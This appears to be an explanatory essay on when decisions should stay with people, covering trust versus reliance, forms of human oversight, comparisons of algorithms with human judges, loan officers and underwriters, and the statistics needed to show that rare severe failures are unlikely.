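# When Decisions Should Stay with People: Trust, Justified Reliance and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions

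## Trust, reliance and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of automated decisions gives a person the power to approve, stop, correct or review what a machine does. Banks, courts, hospitals and public agencies all use it. Software could check a large payment and release it, score a loan application and grant the loan, or read a scan and issue the report, yet in many institutions a person still takes the last step. In October 2026, a number of US banks tightened this rule by barring or restricting AI agents (AI systems that carry out actions, such as payments, rather than only giving advice) in customer accounts. There are serious arguments both that such caution is sound and that it is left over from a time when machines were worse.

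One answer is that people are kept in the process mostly out of habit. Machines often decide better than the people they would replace, and they don't get tired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that the philosopher John Ladd partly agreed in 1989, accepting that computers suit work that demands fast, accurate processing over long, unbroken periods. Adding a person can even do harm. *Humanwashing*, by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and performance fell where the AI was the stronger partner. If decisions about large payments follow that pattern, adding a reviewer costs a salary and makes the decisions worse.

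The other answer is that average accuracy is the wrong test for some decisions. Suppose a system handles 9,999 payments in 10,000 correctly, but the one it gets wrong is a $20 million transfer to a fraudster. Despite the low error rate, the bank may have lost more than the system ever saved. Ladd thought that people do better in situations prone to surprises and accidents, and concluded that they must keep the ability to take back control where a computer error might be disastrous. Other decisions are less costly but more likely to be contested. An applicant refused a loan may want reasons, and someone to argue with, even if the refusal was statistically correct.

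James Moor argued in 1979 that neither computers nor people are automatically the right choice to make a decision, and that an institution has to find out, case by case, how competent the computer is and what would follow from letting it decide. His one exception was that computers should not choose our basic goals and values. His argument is still a good place to start because it makes the choice depend on evidence, whereas people who argue about automation tend to argue about trust, which is an attitude.

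### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed. People rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides. Trust is narrower than reliance. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argues that to trust someone is to depend on their good will towards you, and not merely on their habits, fears or self-interest. In her example, someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, and customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits, but they may no longer trust anyone involved.

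Trust and reliance also differ in what happens when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. Baier observes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Trust leaves a person open to betrayal because it means accepting that the other could do harm and expecting that they won't.

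On this account, a payment system that sends money to the wrong account is like Kant oversleeping, in that it disappoints people who relied on it but does not betray them. The customer may well feel betrayed by the bank, but not by the system. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, drew roughly the same boundary in 1996. She argued that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, because only things with wills can have good will. She counted firms and government bodies among the things with wills, and she left room for artificial agents. This settles little about whether today's AI agents can be trusted, since they are called agents only because they carry out actions.

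Philosophers still disagree about whether machines can be trusted or only relied on. Those who say we can only rely on them argue that trust between people is reliance plus some extra factor, such as good will or moral commitment, and that machines lack the mental states and moral agency to supply it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Baier and Jones, and also on Russell Hardin, for whom trust requires a belief that the trusted person's interests include one's own. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the blunter objection that it is a category mistake to talk of trusting artefacts, and notes that some critics suspect "trustworthy AI" is a marketing ploy.

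Ordinary speech gives some support to the defenders of trust in machines. Viehoff (2023) notes that people readily say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or don't trust the vacuum robot to clean properly. That is weak evidence on its own, because people may say "trust" when they mean only reliance. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) makes a better objection to the first step of the argument against trust in machines, the claim that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. Nobody has found an extra factor that fits all trust, even between people. A child trusts a parent without assessing anything, while colleagues may trust each other's competence with little thought of good will. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting him. If philosophers cannot agree on what trust between people is, it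 is hard to use one account of it to rule out trust in machines.

Distinguishing two kinds of trust resolves some of the dispute. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) separates performance trust, which concerns whether a thing is capable and reliable, from moral trust. Its example is an AI system that selects military targets. The system may find targets reliably, but we may learn nothing about its moral characteristics from that.

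A bank can decide whether to rely on a machine for large payments without settling whether machines can be trusted in Baier's sense. If the sceptics are right that they can't, that gives the bank no reason to keep a person on those payments, because it already relies on vault locks and accounting software that nobody can trust in that sense either. If the defenders are right, trust in a machine is possible but can still be misplaced, as trust in people often is, so the bank needs evidence that it isn't. In both cases, the bank's reliance is justified only if it has adequate evidence that the machine performs well on this task and in these conditions. A good record on small domestic payments to known suppliers is little evidence of how the machine will perform on large foreign payments to new ones.

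Ferrario reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, treating reliance as the basic relation and trust as a measure of how efficiently people can rely on a system, for instance with how little monitoring. The philosophical dispute still has some practical relevance to accountability. A machine that cannot betray anyone may also be unable to answer for what it did, and a customer might want a person to decide for that reason, however accurate the machine is.

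### Relying too much and too little

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) called these errors "misuse" and "disuse", terms that engineers still use. Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring automation properly or can bias their decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each error. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

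Parasuraman and Riley traced much under-reliance to alarms that often go off falsely because their designers ignored how rare the danger was. If 100 of a million payments are fraudulent, an alarm that catches 99% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments will flag 99 frauds and 9,999 honest payments, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. Staff may understandably learn to ignore such an alarm because nearly every alert they see is false, even though it catches almost all the fraud. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard to how this affects the performance of the people who work with the system. They warned that abuse encourages both over-reliance and under-reliance.

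How much people trust a machine does not reliably predict how much they rely on it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Their definition of trust is looser than Baier's, since it does not require good will. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Operators may trust an automated system and still leave it off because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it is not worth the effort. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, also distinguish both trust and reliance from whether the system deserves trust. So a bank cannot learn whether its staff use its payment software well just by surveying their confidence in it.

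The bank wants calibration, which Lee and See define as a match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust can lead to over-reliance, and too little to under-reliance. They also ask how precisely trust tracks differences in capability, and whether a person trusts particular functions or the system as a whole. A payments officer who accepts the software's assessment of an unknown supplier because it has matched invoices flawlessly for a year is mistakenly extending trust in one function to the whole system.

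*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that how often people accept a machine's advice does not show whether they were right to accept it. A reviewer who agrees with 98% of recommendations may have checked all of them or none. An investigator has to look separately at the cases where the advice was correct and the cases where it was wrong. Even then, one accepted error doesn't prove over-reliance, because a person can have excellent grounds for relying on a machine that then fails. A pattern of accepted errors that a competent check would have found is much stronger evidence.

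### Five roles for a person

"Keeping a person involved" can mean quite different arrangements. Suppose a company asks its bank to pay $2 million to a supplier it has never paid.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with machine advice | Reads the machine's risk score alongside the invoice and the customer's history, then decides | The money stays |
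| Prior approval | Accepts or refuses the machine's proposal to pay | The money stays |
| Monitoring | Watches payments as the machine processes them and can stop this one | The money goes |
| Later review | Examines the payment, perhaps as part of a sample, after it has taken effect | The payment stands and the machine carries on as before |
| Setting limits | Fixes in advance whom the machine may pay and how much | The machine works within whatever limits already exist |

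The last column matters most. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human roles by whether the process could produce a decision without the person. Someone who decides with machine advice, or whose approval the payment requires, is a gate, because the process can't finish without them. Someone who monitors, reviews or sets limits is a switch, because they can redirect a process that runs without them. The usual terms are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", respectively, but people use both so loosely that "gate" and "switch" are safer.

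A mandatory sign-off and a right of veto have different results when the person does nothing, though they can look almost the same on an organisation chart. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts them one level apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. Baum and Laux think this is a difference in kind that the scale misses. If the officer is at lunch, the $2 million payment waits under a sign-off rule but goes out under a veto rule once the time to object has passed.

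The other roles differ in timing. Monitoring can save the payment in question, while later review usually can't, though it can change how the machine handles the next one. The distinction depends on whether the reviewer can act before the money leaves, not on the length of the delay. If the bank holds all large payments until a review at five o'clock, Baum and Laux therefore class the reviewer with those who monitor in real time. Arthur Kuflik saw in 1999 that people would have to balance overriding a computer case by case against reviewing it periodically, and he suggested looking at how we already deal with experts such as doctors. Few patients question every prescription, but a patient can look back over a year of treatment and decide to find another doctor.

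Setting limits is the least visible role, and perhaps the one that matters most when machines act too fast for anyone to watch. A driver cannot intervene in automatic emergency braking, but someone can adjust beforehand how readily the brakes respond. In the bank's case, a ceiling of $500,000 on payments to new suppliers would prevent the machine from deciding on the $2 million payment. Baum and Laux count setting limits as human control of a running system only if people can revise the limits in response to how the system behaves, and otherwise as design. Baier raises the same concern about people in her account of trust. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents left in her care, however good her intentions.

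### When a person's presence counts as oversight

None of these positions guarantees that the person does any good. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially, and whom the institution has systematically prepared to do so. An employee who must click "approve" before any payment goes out, but who doesn't judge the payments, is a gate but not an overseer, because the employee never stops a payment that should be stopped. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes this outcome likely.

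Two European laws approach human oversight differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take it to require a person somewhere in the decision. Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory approval could satisfy this requirement as worded. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. A well-prepared person who monitors a system and can stop it may therefore protect customers better than someone who approves every decision.

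Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for the switch, because a person whom the process needs in order to run is part of what needs overseeing. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which an officer who examines a payment and refuses it has overseen something. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since they allow one person to hold both roles. Their worry about independence is more important. A clinician who has worked for years with an intensive-care warning system may come to judge danger by the system's criteria, and her corrections will then tend to miss the same cases. A payments officer who sees only the machine's risk score and its summary of the file has the same problem from the first day.

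Wilson and colleagues call empty human oversight "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing: an organisation mentions a human in the loop to reassure people, without showing what the human achieves. They cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies can let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then escape accountability for the harm. They propose asking who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. A bank that cannot answer these questions about its $2 million payment has no grounds for counting the approver as a safeguard.

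An institution deciding whether to keep a person involved begins by comparing the machine with the people who make the decision now, and by checking whether rare, severe losses could have shown up in the machine's record. It then has to find out whether a reviewer would catch the remaining errors and whether that is worth the cost, and to weigh the reasons for keeping a person that do not depend on accuracy. It makes sense to design the human check, or to plan how to hand the decision to the machine and take it back, only after these steps.

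## Comparing the machine with the people who decide now

A bank deciding whether to use payment software should compare it with the staff who now decide the same cases, not with a perfect system. If the software gets 2% of cases wrong, the staff get 4% wrong, and their mistakes cost about the same, keeping the software out doubles the damage. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, took the same view of the limits that logicians have proved. No computer can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running, but people can't either, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a person.

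The bank often has an error rate for the machine but not for its loan officers. Engineers can run software over last year's files and count its errors, but they can't do the same with an officer. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that once an officer has decided a case with the machine's advice, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it. Some of her errors also leave no trace, since a loan she wrongly refuses never shows up as a loss. And when people made all the decisions, the bank had little reason to count their errors because it had no alternative to compare them with.

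Institutions can therefore come to trust their staff's decisions without having measured how good they are. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, calls human judgement indispensable in German bank lending. It bases this on interviews and gives no error rate for the analysts or the software. Researchers who have studied human decisions closely have sometimes found them poor. Mullainathan, an economist who studies algorithms in criminal justice, describes courts in which judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and the same judge varies from day to day.

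A bank can cheaply get a rough figure for its officers' error rate by giving two of them the same files without telling them it has done so. If they disagree about whether to pay in 20% of cases, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It may be much higher, because they can also both be wrong when they agree.

### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor considered a computer's record and the justifications it produces as evidence of its competence. How much weight each carries depends on the standard used to judge the computer.

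Under clear standards, people can class every decision as correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on horses. Someone who regularly picks winners is good at it even if he can't explain how, and good reasons don't make up for regular losses. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions are hard to class either way, so the record is unclear and the justifications matter more. For example, a colleague can't count how many of a professor's grades are "correct" but can read her reasons for giving them.

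Moor's main example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Experts disagreed about the right therapy in some cases, so MYCIN's record could not be completely clear. But it based its advice on more than 200 explicit rules and could show how it had reached a conclusion, so doctors could check its reasoning. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same experts would have accepted another doctor's recommendations.

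Moor's distinction sorts four common decisions as follows.

| Decision | What later shows whether it was right | What stays unseen or disputed | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting payment fraud | The customer reports a fraud, or confirms the payment | Frauds that victims never notice or report | Mostly clear |
| Granting a loan | The borrower repays or defaults | What refused applicants would have done | Clear for the loans granted |
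| Setting bail | The defendant returns to court or doesn't | What jailed defendants would have done, and how much risk justifies jail | Clear for the prediction, fuzzy for the decision |
| Choosing a sentence | Nothing settles it | How much punishment the crime deserves, and what punishment is for | Fuzzy |

A bank can therefore judge fraud software mainly by its record, but a court would have to judge sentencing software by reading its reasons. Moor added that even under clear standards, reasons matter if the record is missing or untrustworthy, as it is for any newly installed system.

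The reasons a machine gives for its decisions may be weaker evidence now than in 1979. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules that had produced its advice, but a language model can write a persuasive justification for a decision it reached in some other way. One check is to change the fact the justification treats as decisive and see whether the decision changes too.

Moor also warned against crediting a computer with more competence than it has shown. In his example, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which fifth of the staff has the least seniority.

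### From Meehl's clinicians to current AI

Psychologists were comparing people with formulas long before banks had AI, and Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in a 1954 book. Psychologists disagreed about how best to combine information, not who should collect it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, describe two ways of making a prediction from the same data, which may include an interviewer's own ratings. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure makes the prediction.

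Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria were. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl concluded that the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better in all but one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined the results of 136 studies. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

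In roughly half of the studies, neither method was clearly better. That is still a reason to use the formula, because it is cheaper and always gives the same answer for the same file. The studies undermine the assumption that experienced people must be better at weighing up a case. But they mostly tested simple formulas that predicted human health and behaviour, so they don't show how well an AI agent would handle a bank's payments.

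Comparisons of recent AI with professionals are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review several in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. In one from 2025, an AI system correctly diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. However, the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The cases were also chosen for being extreme, and researchers linked to Microsoft were evaluating a Microsoft system. The result is impressive for diagnosis from a written file, but it doesn't show that the system is four times as good as a doctor in normal practice.

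OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to ordinary work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each requiring a finished piece of work like those professionals produce. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and compared the results without knowing which came from a person. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. The graders agreed only to a limited extent, and OpenAI was testing its own models among others. Models have improved since, so this result is probably out of date. Writing a good report on a payment is also a different task from deciding whether to release the money.

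### Outcomes that nobody sees

An institution that uses past cases to compare a machine with its own human decision-makers soon runs into the selective labels problem. A "label" is the known outcome of a case, such as whether a borrower repaid. The labels are selective because the earlier human decisions determined which cases have one. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans.

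Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The loan officers approve 700 and refuse 300, and 70 of the 700 borrowers default. The lender then uses a machine to assess the same applications.

The machine would have refused 100 of the 700 borrowers. The lender can check these refusals because all 100 people received loans. The machine would have avoided 40 defaults but turned away 60 people who repaid.

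The machine would also have approved 100 of the 300 people whom the officers refused. Those 100 people never received a loan, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The machine's 700 borrowers would have included 30 known defaulters and between 0 and 100 more. It might have had fewer than half as many defaults as the officers, or nearly twice as many.

A fair comparison has to include the 100 loans that only the machine would have made, even though their outcomes are unknown. Without them, the machine looks twice as good as the officers, because the default rate is 5% on the 600 applicants whom both would have approved and 10% on all the officers' loans. Assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like borrowers with similar files doesn't solve the problem if the officers refused people because of something that never got into the file, such as an evasive answer at interview.

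D'Amour, explaining work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives an exact expression for how much remains unknown. Let a default cost 1 and the refusal of someone who would have repaid cost ℓ. The difference in average cost between the officers and the machine then lies in a range whose width is

(1 + ℓ) × the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the machine would approve.

If the machine approved those applicants, each would either default, which adds 1 to the total loss, or turn out to have been wrongly refused by the officers, which subtracts ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the range in the example is 2 × 100/1,000, or 0.2 per applicant, wide. The machine could make from 80 fewer mistakes than the officers to 120 more. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range. The lender would have to learn what happens to people like those it now refuses, perhaps by lending to some of them.

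Finding out whether machine advice helps the officers is easier. D'Amour explains that if the lender randomly chooses which applications an officer sees with advice, it can measure the difference in the quality of the decisions exactly, even though some outcomes remain unseen. This assumes that whether someone repays depends only on whether they got the loan, and not on how the lender decided or what it decided about others. The same trial also narrows the range of possible results for a machine working alone, but does not reduce it to a single value.

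The missing cases can also bias which errors an institution cares about. A lender sees its own losses from defaults but never sees the harm to applicants it wrongly refused. An institution that looks only at its own losses will tend to think its staff are too generous.

### Bail decisions in New York

Bail poses the same problem. A judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial, and only defendants who are released can fail to return to court or commit another crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* using data from New York City, where defendants come before judges more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them.

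Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and have the algorithm select the 10 who look riskiest to be jailed. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers can compare how the two groups behaved. They never have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the algorithm only jails more people and never releases anyone the lenient judge jailed.

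By this test, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judges did. The paper's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, which suggested that an algorithm could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances. The paper calls these missed appearances "crime", and they are the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

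These estimates are less secure than the direct comparison. A rule that jails the same number of people but chooses them differently must release some whom the judges jailed. The data can't show how those people would have behaved, so the researchers had to estimate it. Judges may have jailed some of them for good reasons that the files don't record. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how far such hidden reasons could affect the results and still found large gains. But the direct comparison shows only that the algorithm is good at choosing additional people to jail, and provides no evidence about defendants whom even lenient judges refused to release.

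Another objection is that judges may be trying to do more than prevent missed court dates. They may care more about violent crime or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for the aims they measured, but not for others, such as sparing a defendant the loss of a job. The figures also assume that courts would follow the algorithm, but judges often override risk scores.

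### A randomised test of loan decisions

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by letting the machine make real decisions. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large US car lender that did so. From 2013, the lender assigned each application at random, with equal odds, to either a human underwriter, who assesses the risk and sets the terms, or software that did the whole job alone. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in slides on the same study, reported about two million applications, of which 140,000 became loans.

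| | Human underwriters | Software | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on the money lent | 26.4% | 29.1% | 10.2% higher |
| Loans that defaulted | about 23.5% | about 21.9% | 6.8% lower |

The software and the human underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters fell behind on riskier and more complex ones, while the software's results stayed fairly steady. This casts doubt on the common arrangement in which software handles the easy cases and people take the hard ones. German banks use a version of this, according to HIIG, where a green signal approves the loan, a red one refuses it, and a yellow one sends the application to a risk analyst.

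The two findings can both be right. In one of HIIG's examples, the standard process would have turned down parents on parental leave for a mortgage, but a caseworker processed their application by hand because she understood something about their situation that the rules did not take into account. A case can also be hard because many known facts interact, and then a person may have nothing to add and more chances to make a mistake. A bank should find out which kind of hard case it is sending to its analysts.

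In *Rise of the Machines*, her comments on an early version of the study, the economist Indarte (2021) questioned why the software outperformed the underwriters. Underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. The payment per contract gave them a reason to win contracts even on poor terms. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters approved suspiciously many loans just below that threshold. After three years, the software's loans in that group had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The software's advantage may therefore have come partly from the underwriters' bad pay scheme. If so, the lender could have recovered some of the money by paying its underwriters differently, and it should compare the software with that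 option too.

Indarte also wanted data on rejected applicants, to check that the lender had assigned applications at random. She doubted that the results would carry over to small-business loans, where much of what matters about a borrower is not in the file, or to mortgages, where the reasons for default differ from those for car loans. A driver who needs the car to get to work will try hard to keep up the payments, even at a higher interest rate.

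The software charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher than the human underwriters did. Fewer defaults are good for borrowers and lender alike, but part of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more interest. A lender that exists to make money may not mind, but a public lender that exists to widen access to credit might prefer to keep its human underwriters.

### What a fair comparison needs

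The person and the machine must be compared on the same cases. Where software handles green and red applications and analysts handle yellow ones, the analysts may make more errors because they get the hard cases. Assigning cases at random solves this, but it means letting the machine's decisions take effect. A bank that isn't ready for that can run the software silently on the payments its staff are deciding and compare the two sets of decisions afterwards. The bank can often find out whether a stopped payment was genuine by phoning the customer, whereas a lender has no such way to learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

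The machine and the people should also have the same information at the same moment. In *Can Loan Officers Outperform Computers?*, Wang compared loan officers with a model he had fitted to borrowers' actual repayments, which neither an officer nor a working model could have known when the loan was made. He likened this to picking an investment portfolio in 2013 after seeing the data for 2014. The model also had more than 700 data points about each borrower, according to a version of the paper that the World Economic Forum (2014) published. The officers proved valuable despite the model's advantage, which strengthened his conclusion, but a win for the model would have shown little because that advantage could have explained it.

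Testing a bank officer and the software on the same information shows which judges better, but the bank also needs to know which works better in practice. If the officer can ring a supplier to check an invoice and the software can't, a test that forbids the call won't show the bank how well she does her job. The bank should test each with the information it would normally have.

The conditions in which people make decisions can matter as much as the information they have. In one experiment, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that algorithms were more accurate than people under other conditions. The gap was especially wide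 when participants did not learn immediately whether each prediction was right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the first experiment, which provided it, probably made human judgement look better than it is in court.

Software and staff need to be judged by the same measure, which has to count both the fraud they miss and the honest payments they stop. Software can catch more fraud than staff simply by stopping more payments, just as a judge can prevent more missed court dates by jailing every defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared crime at the same jailing rate. Similarly, a bank can compare how much fraud software and staff each catch for the same number of honest payments stopped.

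The measure must also reflect what the institution is for. A payments team exists to protect customers' money and let honest payments through, so the bank should count the money lost and the honest customers delayed. It should not score the software by how often it agrees with past staff decisions, even though those are already on file, because software that corrected staff mistakes would then score worse.

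## Checking whether the record covers rare and severe losses

Even a fair comparison can favour the worse option if a few errors cause most of the loss. Suppose a bank's staff make 100 errors a year on large payments, at an average cost of $5,000 each, or $500,000 in total. Software handling the same payments would make only 20 errors of that size, costing $100,000. But the software also has a flaw that creates a one-in-ten chance each year of sending $20 million to a fraudster. That adds $2 million to its average annual cost, so the software's errors cost the bank about four times as much as the staff's, even though it makes fewer of them.

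The bank would probably not find this out from a trial. A five-year trial has a 59% chance of not including the large loss, in which case the software would appear to save $400,000 a year. The bank could reach this wrong conclusion even if it measured everything correctly, because the trial was too short. Before relying on software for transactions where an error would be very costly, hard to reverse, or both, the bank needs to know how rare a failure could be and still show up in its records.

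### What a clean record shows

After n independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Cases are independent if a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely.

To derive the rule, suppose the machine fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

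(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases would have been less than 5%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record can't show that. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that two medical researchers, Hanley and Lippman-Hand, made this point in 1983 about complications that doctors had not yet seen.

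Suppose a bank makes 10,000 very large transfers a year and tolerates one error in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that its software meets this standard, the bank needs about 300,000 error-free transfers, or 30 years of records. After one error-free year, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 in 10,000, thirty times the rate the bank tolerates. Software that averages three errors a year would still have a 5% chance of an error-free first year.

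If the record contains one error, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the bank would need about 474,000 transfers, or 47 years of records, with no second error. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the same pattern for a much looser standard, a failure rate of 5% with 90% confidence. A tester needs 45 trials if there are no failures, 77 if there is one and 105 if there are two.

Current tests of AI agents fall far short of the bank's standard. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should qualify for a job only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability, and not just its measured success rate, reaches the target. The rule is sensible, but the paper's worked example uses 750 audits of medical records and a reliability target of 76%, with people reviewing some of the cases. Even an agent that got all 750 right could have an error rate of 1 in 250.

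They also warn against counting the same evidence twice. Five runs of an agent on one case aren't five independent cases, and an evaluator may have to group cases that come from the same customer. If most of the bank's 10,000 transfers go to the same 200 suppliers, a clean year may amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent cases.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with software that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They took a Bayesian approach, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them with evidence. If the observer starts with no opinion and the software has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it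 will run for another t hours is

T / (T + t).

If the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take one computer about 114,000 years.

Engineers start with some evidence about reliability, because they know how a team built the software and how its earlier products performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this evidence helps, but argue that it falls well short of what such requirements demand. Nobody had a good measure of how similar a new program was to its predecessors, and repairing one fault can introduce another. Testing also finds the frequent faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

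Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and thought it still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but these left doubt about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the test could recognise a wrong result. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since this depends on the system and the evidence. They preferred that an institution wanting to go ahead without proof decide openly how much risk to accept rather than overstate the technical evidence.

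Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. Human driving in the US led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars did have fatal crashes at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them.

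A larger fleet gathers the evidence much faster. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the same 275 million miles in six weeks. But putting that many cars on the road is already widespread use, so the public bears the risk while the company collects the evidence.

This is roughly what has happened since, though over years rather than weeks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

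An independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

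Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and that Waymo's cars kept to city streets, often slow ones. Researchers can't make the same comparison for most rivals. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

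The evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. The record is therefore only now about long enough to show that the cars kill no more often than average drivers, and it could show this only if it contained no deaths. The evidence on serious injuries still makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, because similar collisions cause both.

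A bank can't assume that its small errors predict its large ones. Software that rarely misreads an invoice may still accept a skilled forgery, because the two errors have different causes.

### What the formula leaves out

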